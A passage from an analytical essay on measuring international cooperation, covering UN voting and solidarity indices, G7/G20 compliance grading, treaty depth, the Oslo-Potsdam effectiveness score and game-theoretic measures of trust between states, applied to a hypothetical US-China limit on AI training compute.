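Global Nation calls the contrast between polls and votes "the Great Disconnect". But consensus is a very demanding test, because one member can break it by asking for a vote. The voting record in *Countries' Support for UN-Based Multilateralism*, from the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), the research network behind UN-Mi, suggests that such requests explain much of the contrast. The paper counts 550 recorded votes in the Assembly from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 192 took place in 2025, more than twice the average of about 90 a year over the previous four years.

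More than 170 countries often voted for the 2025 resolutions that mentioned sustainability or the UN's development goals, with only two or three against. Argentina and the United States opposed almost all of them. Most governments therefore still agreed with one another on these subjects. The drop in consensus is real and matters a good deal when the dissenter is the United States. But it is poor evidence that governments in general have moved away from their publics, because consensus would collapse even if 191 governments became more cooperative and two began to object to everything.

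The gap is easier to see in the United States, where public support rose for all three statements while the government voted against nearly every other country. Even there, the polls and the votes cover different subjects, so someone can want taxes spent on global problems and have no view on a resolution about energy connectivity.

The polling has its own limits. Ipsos, a polling company, interviewed about 22,000 people in 31 countries, none of them low-income. In countries such as India and Brazil, the sample is more urban than the population. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) explains that each middle-income country contributes 6% to the global figure and each high-income country 1.1%. This weighting is meant to correct for the many small rich countries in the sample without letting China and India decide the result, but it also means that Peru counts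 more than five times as much as Germany, which has more than twice Peru's population.

Agreement rose for all three statements in 24 of the 31 countries, and in every generation. Global Nation attributes the change partly to a backlash against American threats, trade wars and military action. That is plausible, but the three questions measure only agreement, not the reasons for it. In Global Nation's 2025 report, Hope and Damluji called that year's declines of two to four points a serious warning because such attitudes normally change very slowly. The gains of six and seven points in 2026 more than reversed those declines, so either these attitudes are less stable than Hope and Damluji assumed, or some of the movement in both years is noise.

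The noise is greatest for single countries. Seven of the 31 countries lost majority support for international enforcement between 2024 and 2025, according to Global Nation's *Global Solidarity in 2025* (2025). In Hungary, agreement dropped from 61% to 45%. The Hungarian sample is about 500 people, giving a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop. But Péter Krekó, a social psychologist who wrote about his country for Hope and Damluji's report, notes that even reliable surveys sometimes produce odd results from one year to the next. The Rockefeller Foundation's *New Global Poll*, a separate survey from September 2026, found that support for international cooperation was holding steady.

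None of the three statements tests whether people would give anything up. The question about taxes comes closest because it mentions a cost, but it names no amount, and people who answer yes don't have to pay anything. On enforcement, Hope and Damluji observe that it is easy to support an effective enforcer that doesn't exist.

### Ranking countries by their support for the UN

The scorecard does not rank countries, on the view that a team's success is best judged as a whole. UN-Mi, by contrast, scores each member state from 0 to 100. The average in 2026 was 65.

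| Indicator | What raises a country's score | Median country |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | ratifying more of 60 major UN treaties | 85% |
| Votes | voting with the majority in the General Assembly, 2021–2025 | 76% |
| Membership | belonging to more of 24 UN organisations | 24 |
| Conflict and militarisation | a smaller military burden and fewer conflicts abroad | 1.86, where 1 is best and 5 worst |
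| Unilateral sanctions | having fewer in force without Security Council approval | 4 |
| Money | paying UN dues on time and, for rich countries, giving more aid | 66 out of 100 for punctuality |

Barbados is first in 2026, ahead of Antigua and Barbuda, Uruguay, and Trinidad and Tobago. The United States is last. It has ratified fewer than 60% of the treaties and voted with the majority 23% of the time, but only about 5% in 2025. SDSN puts the four lowest countries between 3.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the mean. If the United States is the one at 5.0, its score is about 2 out of 100.

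China falls in the fourth of five categories, "inconsistent support", together with Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The fifth contains only the United States, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. All five permanent members of the Security Council are therefore in the bottom two categories. The fourth category runs from about 38 to 59 points, so countries in it, such as China and France, can have very different scores. The boundaries also depend on the scores of all the countries, so if every country lost ten points, each would stay in its category and the categories would not show that support had fallen.

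The index counts both votes against the majority and unilateral sanctions as a lack of support, and these two choices account for much of the difference between countries' scores.

The case for counting votes is that the General Assembly is the UN's main decision-making body and every member has one vote there. A government may have good reasons to oppose a particular resolution, but a country in the minority on most of 550 votes is plainly at odds with the other members. Votes are also public and cover every country, so the data are hard to dispute. Other researchers compare the votes of two states to estimate how close they are politically.

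But a government can usually vote without giving anything up. One that already agrees with the majority can score 100% without changing any policy, which is harmony in Keohane's terms, not cooperation. The indicator also measures agreement with the majority regardless of what the resolution says. A state that votes no because it thinks a text is too weak scores the same as one that votes no because it wants no action. Each state counts equally towards the majority, so Barbados has as much weight as India. Absences presumably lower the score too, because it is the share of times a country voted with the majority, and this would penalise small missions that can't attend every vote.

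SDSN bases its treatment of sanctions on UN resolutions that describe unilateral coercive measures as contrary to international law and the UN Charter. Sanctions can hurt people who have no say in what their government does. If each powerful state decides alone whom to punish, the Security Council has little authority. The United States uses these sanctions far more than any other country, followed by European states.

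UN-Mi counts a sanction as unilateral if the Security Council did not authorise it, even when many countries impose it together, and it counts the European Union's sanctions against each member separately. After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU governments agreed on joint sanctions and accepted losses in trade and energy. That looks more like cooperation in the strict sense than most of what raises a country's UN-Mi score, but it lowers the score of every EU country. The Security Council could not have authorised the sanctions, because Russia has a veto. Any permanent member that starts a war can likewise block authorisation, so that sanctions imposed in response lower the scores of the countries that impose them.

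The indicator for conflict and militarisation has a similar weakness, since a country that rearms because it fears an invasion loses points. Supporters of the measure can reply that the UN Charter calls for members to live in peace as good neighbours, and that an arms build-up takes money from development whatever the motive. Which side is right depends on whether the index is meant to measure how closely a country's behaviour matches the Charter or how willing its government is to cooperate. A small island with few soldiers and little use for sanctions can match the Charter more easily than a large state with hostile neighbours, so Barbados's position may partly reflect its circumstances as well as its policies.

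The indicator for money is closer to cooperation in the strict sense. It measures whether a country pays its dues on time, not their size, which depends on its ability to pay. Rich countries are also judged on aid as a share of national income. SDSN reports that the rankings are broadly robust to changes in statistical method, especially at the top and bottom, but this doesn't show whether joint sanctions belong on the list.

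### Why the three scores can move apart

The three scores cover overlapping years and often use similar data, but the same event can affect them quite differently. The table shows only direct effects, assuming nothing else changes.

| Event | Multilateralism Index | Solidarity Scorecard | UN-Mi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States ratifies the Convention on the Rights of the Child | rises | no change | rises for the United States |
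| EU governments jointly impose sanctions without Security Council approval | no change | no change | falls for each of them |
| A pandemic lockdown cuts emissions | rises | rises | no change |
| More people say their taxes should go towards global problems | no change | rises | no change |
| The United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI laboratories | no change | no change | no change |

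The Multilateralism Index's participation score rose over the past decade because more states joined treaties and donors paid more. UN-Mi scores fell in many countries between 2015 and 2025, mostly because of military spending and conflicts, and in Europe also because of sanctions. A government can ratify a treaty, increase its payments to the UN, buy more weapons and impose sanctions on a neighbour all at the same time, so a rise in one score doesn't show that the other is wrong.

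The same votes can move two of the scores in opposite directions. Suppose a country votes with the majority on 70 of 100 contested resolutions, which gives it 70% on UN-Mi's voting indicator. The next year, the United States demands a vote on 100 more resolutions that used to pass by consensus, and the country supports them all. It has now voted with the majority 170 times out of 200, or 85%. The scorecard's measure of consensus falls, while UN-Mi's voting indicator rises for this country and most others, although only one government has changed its behaviour.

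## Measuring whether agreements change what states do

Ratifying a treaty raises a country's UN-Mi score whether or not its government then does what the treaty requires. Since 1996 the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded how far the members of the G7 (seven rich democracies plus the European Union) keep the promises their leaders make at yearly summits. The G20 Research Group, also at Toronto, does the same for the G20, which also includes China, India and Russia. The grades measure compliance, which means doing what an agreement requires, whether or not the agreement is the reason.

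### Grading summit promises

Volunteers, including students, split a summit's closing documents into separate commitments. They found 148 at the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and chose 20 to follow for a year. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The groups average these grades and often convert them to percentages:

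percentage = 50 × (score + 1)

A member that gets 0 on everything therefore has a compliance rate of 50%, so the averages are higher than the share of commitments fully met. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, gives 78% as the G7's average for all years and subjects, while Rapson and Kirton (2024) report that members have fully met only 62% of G7 commitments and 54% of G20 ones.

The latest G7 grades, in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026), cover two promises on AI. Rudolph and MacKellar's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) covers one from the previous summit. The latest G20 grade for an AI promise appears to be in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024). Wu and Kaur's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) contains grades for 13 promises, none of them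 about AI.

| Summit | Promise on AI | Score | Members without full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, 2025 | keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | +0.75 (88%) | Japan, United States |
| G7, 2025 | adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | +0.75 (88%) | Japan, United Kingdom |
| G7, 2024 | work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | +0.88 (94%) | France |
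| G20, 2023 | promote cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | +1.00 (100%) | none |

All four scores are above the average for their summit, which was 80% for the G7 in 2025, 92% for the G7 in 2024 and, according to the G20 Research Group, 85% for the G20 in 2023. Kirton found the same for earlier G7 summits, with an average of 92% on AI, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But he had grades for only four of the 127 promises G7 leaders have made on AI and quantum technology. One was about retraining workers, another about sharing research results, and a third about rallying partners before a conference. Average compliance is also lower in a broader category, at 74% for 22 promises on digital technology, AI and quantum together, according to *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit in Évian.

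None of the four promises in the table commits a government to restraint. Two are to expand the use of AI, which a government trying to win an AI race would probably want anyway. The G20 promise is to hold discussions, and China, Russia and the United States all kept it. Under scoring rules like these, the United States and China would get full marks just for holding the next exchange of views they announced in September 2026.

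The rules also reward the number of actions more than their size. For the 2024 promise on work, a G7 member needed four "strong" actions for a +1. Rudolph and MacKellar list adding AI to school curriculums and leading international summits as examples of strong actions. Attending a meeting is a "weak" action. In 2025 the G7 also promised to help people, especially women and disadvantaged communities, gain skills for jobs in quantum technology. Canada got +1, and the first evidence van Nieuwstadt and Goheen cite is a grant of about C$656,000 for a project on workplaces for women with episodic disabilities. The grant's connection with quantum jobs is hard to see.

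The most serious problem is that the grade does not depend on whether the summit made a difference. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which sets the rules for both groups, calls for conscious new or altered effort after the summit but does not require strict causality. A member that had already done everything before the summit also gets full marks if it does not go back on it. The manual also advises graders, when choosing which promises to grade, to consider whether governments can carry them out within a year, which tilts the sample towards easy promises.

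These choices make some sense, because volunteers can count public actions but can't know a cabinet's motives, and a government that keeps a good policy in place deserves some credit. The grades are useful for finding broken promises but much less useful for comparing years. G7 compliance fell from 96% for the 2023 summit to 80% for the 2025 one, which could mean that governments became less reliable or that they promised harder things.

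### Depth, or how much an agreement asks

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the general objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accept that states mostly comply with treaties, even without much threat of punishment. But they argue that this proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Someone who counts only wrong notes may wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

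The count leaves out depth. Ideally, depth would measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation an agreement captures. Nobody knows that figure, so Downs and colleagues instead define depth as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have cut its tariffs by 8% anyway, a treaty that requires a 10% cut is shallow, even if the country complies perfectly. What would have happened without the agreement is called the counterfactual, and they suggest estimating it from the situation when states signed or from the trend in the years before.

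The 2025 G7 summit may be an example. Every member got full marks for a promise to "enhance border management and enforcement", which most of these governments were pursuing anyway. The lowest score, −0.38 (31%), was for a promise to draw up a joint roadmap with minimum standards for critical minerals markets, on which no member got full marks. Two promises are too few to establish a pattern, but averaging their scores ignores any difference in how demanding they were.

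Toronto researchers have tried to grade how much change a promise requires. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, scored each commitment's "ambition" out of five, partly by whether it kept or changed the status quo. Wording such as "we will continue to" counted as keeping it. The current manual has a scale for the depth of government action, from a mention in a speech up to enforcement in the courts. Depth of action is different from ambition, since a government can pass a law that it had already planned.

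Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Suppose that a trade treaty is worth *C* to a state in each period, compared with having no treaty, and that cheating for one period is worth *D*. If the other side responds by suspending the treaty for *T* periods, cheating does not pay as long as

*D* − *C* ≤ *C* × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where δ is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. In their example δ is 0.95 and both states would charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if cheating leads to a suspension of two periods, which multiplies *C* by about 1.85. A permanent suspension multiplies it by 19. But the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so even a permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

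The history of arms control fits this argument fairly well. A 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers near its existing level. The next agreement, SALT II, let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. In trade and European integration, deeper agreements came with stronger courts and penalties. Downs and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mostly required cuts that polluters were ready to make voluntarily. But those studies date from the early 1990s, and governments later tightened the protocol considerably.

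Some deep agreements have needed little enforcement. A 1991 treaty cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear warheads by about 40% without any provision for enforcement, and Downs and colleagues count it, with some hesitation, as one of these agreements. They hesitate because the Soviet Union was collapsing, and its successor might have cut its arsenal without the treaty.

The researchers they criticise, whom they call the "managerial school", give institutions more credit. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or staff to comply, or circumstances have changed. Punishing such a state is burdensome and can start a cycle of retaliation. An institution can do more by settling disputes, paying for equipment and making each side's conduct visible. This visibility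 also deters states from cheating deliberately, because they have less to gain if they expect to be found out.

This reply explains failures of capacity well but some famous violations poorly. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced, which neither ambiguous wording nor a shortage of funds can explain. But Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are less common than game theorists assume. In an assurance game, each state wants to hold back if the other does, so an agreement could change behaviour a great deal without any penalties. We should therefore expect high compliance with little enforcement both from a shallow treaty and from a deep one in an assurance game. Telling them apart requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty.

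### The Oslo-Potsdam score

Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz built a score around that estimate in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000). Researchers call the approach the Oslo-Potsdam solution, after the cities where its main developers worked. It places what happened on a scale between two reference points:

score = (actual performance − performance without the agreement) / (collective optimum − performance without the agreement)

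The collective optimum is the result that would be best for all the countries together, after subtracting the cost of reaching it. A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved the collective optimum. The score thus combines both definitions of depth that Downs and colleagues discuss, but applies them to what states did rather than what they signed.

Suppose that a group of countries would emit 100 million tonnes of a pollutant without an agreement, that 40 million would be best for them jointly, and that they actually emit 70 million. The score is (70 − 100) / (40 − 100) = 0.5, so the agreement has closed half of the gap. If the treaty had set a limit of 75 million tonnes, compliance would be perfect even though half of the gap remained.

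Anyone can, in principle, measure the actual emissions of 70 million tonnes. The other two figures are estimates, and the score changes considerably with them. The table keeps actual emissions fixed and the optimum at 40 million tonnes.

| Estimated emissions without the agreement (million tonnes) | Score |
|---|---|
| 120 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0.00 |
| 60 | −0.50 |

A compliance grade would be the same in every row. On the last estimate, the agreement made things worse, perhaps because countries treated its limit as permission to pollute. The score is also more sensitive to the estimate when the two reference points are close together. Lowering the estimate from 120 to 100 reduces the score by 0.13, while lowering it from 80 to 60 reduces the score by 0.75.

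Helm and Sprinz applied the score to European agreements on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which cause acid rain. They found that the sulphur rules had a positive effect but fell clearly short of the collective optimum. The sulphur rules look much more successful when judged by compliance. All parties to a 1985 protocol met its target of cutting sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. But some were already moving away from coal or had other reasons to cut emissions, so those reductions belong in the counterfactual.

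The political scientist Oran Young criticised the method in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), mainly because both reference points are hard to determine. An agreement can change the options that people consider, by paying for research or spreading a new technology, which makes it hard to imagine the same world without it. The optimum depends on how one values a dead lake or a lost job. A single score also doesn't show who gained or whether the problem was trivial or grave.

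Jon Hovi, Sprinz and Arild Underdal defended the approach in the same journal. The best argument for it is that anyone who calls a treaty a success is already assuming something about what would have happened without it, and writing that assumption down lets others challenge it. This is persuasive as long as the score comes with a range, because a single figure to two decimal places would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

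### What studies of many treaties have found

Another way to estimate the counterfactual is to compare states that joined a treaty with similar states that did not, or the same states before and after joining. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) gathered such evidence from 224 studies across all fields of policy and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

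Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that states intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to make treaties in these fields more effective. This finding supports Downs and colleagues against the managerial school.

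The review gives the managerial school some support. Where treaties worked, they seemed to work through socialisation, with governments adopting the norms of those around them, rather than through slower legal processes. The finding on enforcement also has the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described. States may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more powerful than it is. But if a treaty also changes the behaviour of countries that never joined, comparing members with non-members will understate its effect.

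The security treaties are the closest comparison for AI, and they are in the weaker group. But an average over many treaties can't show what one agreement between two states would do, particularly if it included inspections and a real penalty for cheating.

### An agreement to limit AI development

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train the largest AI models, and three years later the largest training run used four times as much as the largest run in the year they signed. To measure the agreement's effect, someone would have to estimate how much the largest run would have used without it.

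Extending the previous trend, as Downs and colleagues suggest for other treaties, works badly when growth is exponential. If training runs would have doubled every year, the counterfactual is 8 units. If they would have tripled, it is 27. If shortages of chips or electricity would have slowed growth, it might be only 5. With an optimum of 2 units, the scores are:

- doubling: (4 − 8) / (2 − 8) = 0.67
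- tripling: (4 − 27) / (2 − 27) = 0.92
- shortages: (4 − 5) / (2 − 5) = 0.33

Sulphur emissions at least provided a fairly stable starting point. AI developers could also announce larger plans before the talks to make any limit look like a sacrifice.

A deeper problem is that what states would do without an agreement depends on which game describes the AI race. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, two states would race, but in an assurance game they could either race or both hold back. An agreement that got two racing states to hold back would have made a very large difference, while one that wrote down restraint they already expected would have made almost none, even though both agreements could have the same text and perfect compliance.

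The actual performance may also be uncertain. A secret training run would not appear in the 4 units. Computing power is also only a stand-in for what a model can do, so if better algorithms let developers build a more dangerous system with the same computing power, the score could improve while the danger grew.

The optimum is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be, and on what people would lose by getting useful AI later. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible may put the optimum at 8 units, the same as the counterfactual under doubling. The formula then divides by zero and gives no score. Someone who puts the optimum at 6 gets a score of 2, meaning the agreement went twice as far as it should have. Someone who wants no such training runs gets a score of 0.5.

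The formula also assumes that each step towards the optimum is worth the same. That may be roughly true of acid rain, where less sulphur usually means less damage, but it may not be true of AI if the danger rises sharply at some level of capability. If systems became uncontrollable at 3 units, holding them to 4 instead of 8 would close two-thirds of the gap and might delay the danger, but they would still be above the threshold.

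## Measuring trust between two states

Two states in an assurance game may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Measuring trust could therefore help predict whether an AI agreement would work. Trust is a state's willingness to be vulnerable to another state's choices because it expects the other not to exploit that vulnerability. Researchers can't observe this expectation directly, so they have looked for traces of it in treaty clauses, United Nations votes, news reports and opinion polls.

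### Why trust is hard to observe

Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, defines trust as A's estimate of the probability that B will do what A prefers, and trustworthiness as the actual probability. The two can differ, so a rise in trust isn't always good. A government that comes to trust a partner who is planning to cheat is worse off than before.

On this definition, a statement about trust has to specify who trusts whom to do what. The United States might be confident that China would answer a call on a crisis line but doubt that it would report a secret training run. A single score for the two countries can't represent both judgments. Bauer also complains that researchers often define trust one way and then measure something else.

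Trust between states is also hard to measure because a president, an intelligence service and a legislature may hold quite different beliefs about a rival. An election can quickly replace some of these officials, while an agreement is supposed to last for years. Most formal models treat the state as a single actor. This simplification is workable because a state either signs an agreement or doesn't, but researchers still have no particular person whose belief they could record.

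The same cooperative act can also have several causes. A small country that lets its neighbour patrol its airspace may trust the neighbour, fear it, or have no air force of its own. During the Second World War, the United States fought Germany alongside the Soviet Union and sent it large quantities of supplies, but hid the atomic bomb project from the Soviet government. A count of joint actions would have given the relationship a high score, although the two countries cooperated because they had a common enemy.

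The political scientist Aaron Hoffman tried to deal with this in *A Conceptualization of Trust in International Relations* (2002) by separating the attitude from the behaviour. He defines trust as a willingness to put one's interests under another's control, based on an uncertain belief that the other won't use this discretion to do harm. A trusting relationship exists when leaders act on that belief and hand over some discretion. He suggests looking at leaders' reasons for their decisions, how closely they supervise the other side, and how tightly the rules bind it. A state that gives up control under threat doesn't count as trusting. The approach takes account of motives, but the best evidence of them is often in archives that governments open decades later.

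In *Trusting relationships in international politics* (2014), Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka propose a sign of trust that is easier to observe, the absence of hedging. Hedging means keeping protections, such as exit clauses or reserves, in case a partner fails to cooperate. States may also cooperate, talk of trust, or make a calculated decision to accept vulnerability, but in Keating and Ruzicka's view none of these is enough to show that trust exists, because the United States and the Soviet Union did all three without having a trusting relationship. They see better evidence in the alliance between the United States and Japan, where trust could develop as protections became unnecessary.

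A state that does not hedge does not necessarily trust the other state, because it may lack the means to hedge or have nothing at stake. *From trust to trusting* (2025) belongs to more recent research that studies trust as a practice, something officials do from day to day. Practices are easier to observe than beliefs, but an observer still has to work out why the officials behave as they do.

### How much trust cooperation requires

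Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. How strong that belief must be for a state to cooperate depends on the payoffs. In the assurance game described earlier, the numbers only ranked the outcomes, but here their size matters too. Suppose a state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it alone pushes ahead, 2 if both push ahead, and 0 if it alone holds back. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back.

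- expected payoff from holding back: 4*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- expected payoff from pushing ahead: 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is at least as good as pushing ahead if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival cooperates. This means *p* must be at least 2/3, so a state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to cooperate should still push ahead.

The threshold moves with the payoffs. If *R* is the payoff from mutual restraint, *T* the payoff from exploiting the other side, *P* the payoff when both push ahead and *S* the payoff from being exploited, the state needs

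*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*))

The table changes one thing at a time. "In time" means early enough for the victim to push ahead too, so both sides get 2.

| Change to the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| none | 67% |
| being exploited is worth −4 instead of 0 | 86% |
| being exploited is worth 1 instead of 0 | 50% |
| exploiting the other side is worth 3.5 instead of 3 | 80% |
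| inspectors catch half of all cheating in time | 40% |
| inspectors catch 90% of cheating in time | 10% |

If inspections catch half of all cheating, a state that cooperates while the other cheats gets 1 on average instead of 0, and a state that cheats on a cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 3. Cooperation is therefore poor evidence of trust. Two states that each put the other's chance of cooperating at only 45% could keep a well-inspected agreement, while two that put it at 60% could fail to keep an uninspected one.

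Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, express the same calculation in terms of mistrust, the probability that the rival is a type that always acts aggressively. With the payoffs above, a state can tolerate mistrust of up to one third. They stress that trust has to be mutual. If everyone knows that A is well-meaning but A doubts B, A will push ahead to protect itself, and B, expecting this, will do the same. Even when both trust each other enough, a race remains a possible equilibrium, so a perfect measure of trust could show that cooperation was possible but not that it would happen.

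The order of moves also matters. If A moves first and B responds in kind to what it sees, pushing ahead guarantees A a payoff of 2, so A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B is well-meaning. But B may misread A's move. The threshold rises to 56% if B mistakes restraint for aggression one time in ten, and is back at 67% if B does so one time in four.

Kydd disagrees with Acemoglu and Wolitzky about how much a history of conflict reveals about states' intentions. In Kydd's model, conflicts between two states that both want security are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially when information is good. Acemoglu and Wolitzky let the states meet repeatedly and find that the result depends on whether a state knows that its rival has misread it. If it knows, two well-meaning states eventually learn to cooperate. If it doesn't, a single error can start a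 conflict that never ends, and such conflicts can be common even when errors are very rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume, however, that neither state looks beyond the current round. More patient leaders might take a risk now to learn something, which would make the conflict easier to escape. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could help if it lets each side find out what the other thought it saw.

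### Costly signals

A state can try to raise a rival's trust by doing something a hostile state would be unwilling to do. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is well-meaning, and B then withdraws troops from their shared border. If a well-meaning state would do this 80% of the time and a hostile one 20% of the time, A should raise its estimate to 80%, which is above the threshold of 67%. If a hostile state would do it 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to 57%, and A should still push ahead. The gesture must therefore be a greater sacrifice for a hostile state than for a well-meaning one, not just a large sacrifice.

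Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A leader who hoped to expand into Western Europe would have had strong reasons to keep those troops. The cut was persuasive because it made an attack harder, not because it was expensive.

Repetition can make it worthwhile to hold back first even when trust is below the one-round threshold. Suppose the states play twice with the payoffs above, and a hostile state pushes ahead both times. If A holds back first, it gets 4 + 4 with a well-meaning rival and 0 + 2 with a hostile one. If A pushes ahead first, it gets 3 + 2 with a well-meaning rival and 2 + 2 with a hostile one. Holding back first is at least as good if A puts the chance of a well-meaning rival at 40% or more. With less trust than that, neither state holds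 back first, so neither learns anything about the other.

The weak point is the assumption about the hostile state. A patient hostile state might hold back in the first round to exploit its rival in the second, especially if more is at stake then. B's good behaviour on small matters may therefore be very weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage in AI.

### Treaty clauses

Of the available indicators, hedging is the closest to these models, because a state that protects itself shows that it takes the risk of exploitation seriously. Kendall Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations* (2018), built a systematic measure of trust by examining how European microstates have dealt with their partners over the past few centuries. Most of these microstates hedge by agreeing only to arrangements that include opt-out clauses, a large say in joint decisions, or sunset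 provisions, which end an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it.

Trust turned out well for some microstates and badly for others. Stiles presents Luxembourg as a warning against trust and San Marino as an argument for it, and he uses Liechtenstein to illustrate the merits of hedging and Monaco its limits. His conclusion that trust is neither essential for cooperation nor a guarantee of safety is consistent with the arithmetic of inspections.

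A hedging measure should be good at predicting what a state will ask for in its next negotiation. As a measure of trust, it can be distorted by bargaining power and shared interest. A microstate surrounded by one large neighbour may accept an agreement with no exit clause because it has no choice, and two states that want the same thing may omit the clause because neither expects to need it. The measure would record trust in both cases. It would also leave out many of the hedges that large states have, because those hedges are outside the treaty. If the United States and China signed an AI agreement with no exit clause, both would still have their own laboratories, chips and engineers to fall back on.

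Researchers disagree about whether an exit clause in a treaty shows trust or hedging. Moyer, Sweijs and colleagues (2017), in *Appendix to Interdependence and Power in a Globalized World*, describe the data behind an index of how much influence one state has over another. They treat clauses that let a party suspend its obligations as a sign of trust, because each side is leaving itself less protected if the other fails to comply. Stiles treats opt-out clauses as hedging. Both readings can be right about the same clause, because letting one state leave protects that state and exposes the other. Most clauses let either side leave, so whoever codes the treaty has to decide whose exposure to count.

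### Votes and alliances

A much larger body of research compares states' foreign policies. The most common measure is the S-score, which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter introduced in 1999:

S = 1 − 2 × (sum of the differences between two states / largest possible sum)

S runs from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for identical policies. A researcher using United Nations votes might code yes as 1, abstention as 2 and no as 3, so that two states can differ by at most 2 on each vote. Suppose that on ten resolutions they vote the same way six times, are one step apart twice, and take opposite sides twice. The differences add up to 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6 out of a possible 20, and S is 1 − 2 × 6/20 = 0.4. If the General Assembly then votes on ten more resolutions that both states support, the differences are still 6, but out of 40, and S rises to 0.7 even though neither state has changed its position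 on anything.

Before S, researchers used a rank correlation called tau-b. *Comparing measures of political similarity* (Bennett and Rupert, 2003) noted that S and tau-b can give quite different estimates of how similar two states are, and compared how the two measures perform in studies of conflict. S is awkward to apply to alliances. Most pairs of states have no alliance, so two states will usually agree about most other states because neither is allied with them.

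The United States and China have an S score well into the positive half of the scale, even though they have no allies in common and their armed forces prepare to fight each other. Suppose there are 190 other countries, American defence pacts cover 50 of them (which is roughly right), and China's only pact is with North Korea. The two states then differ on 51 countries, so S is 1 − 2 × 51/190, or about 0.46. Cohen's kappa, an alternative that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is about −0.01.

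The collection *Downloadable Dyadic Foreign Policy Similarity Data Sets* offers S alongside kappa and two other measures that correct for chance, including an Alignment Index that Benati and Capurri published in 2026. Correcting for chance is a clear improvement, but the alliance data still reduce very different commitments to a few codes. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) points out that most of Russia's alliances differ greatly from its alliance with France before the First World War, which committed each country to fight for the other.

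In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten use votes in a different way. They place each state at an "ideal point" on a line and give each resolution a dividing point, with likely supporters on one side and likely opponents on the other. They use resolutions that come back year after year to keep the line comparable over time. If the Assembly holds more votes on one divisive subject, two states' rate of agreement may drop, but their ideal points should stay roughly the same.

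Ideal points are therefore better than S at separating a change in policy from a change in the agenda, and they should predict how a state will vote on similar resolutions. But neither method measures what one state expects from another. Similar voting can come from a common ideology or from dependence on the same donor. Two governments could even distrust each other because they have the same aim, as they would if each wanted to be the only country with superintelligence.

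### Positions in a network of events

Votes and alliances change slowly, and they describe how two states relate to everyone else more than how they treat each other. *Measuring International Relations using Latent Network Approach* (Lamberova, 2020) instead uses events from 1996 to 2016 that software extracted from daily news by about 300 publishers. Each type of event has an intensity from −10, for actions such as using military force, to 10, for actions such as demobilising troops. Lamberova kept only the events between government bodies, added them up for each year, and put the positive and negative ones in separate networks.

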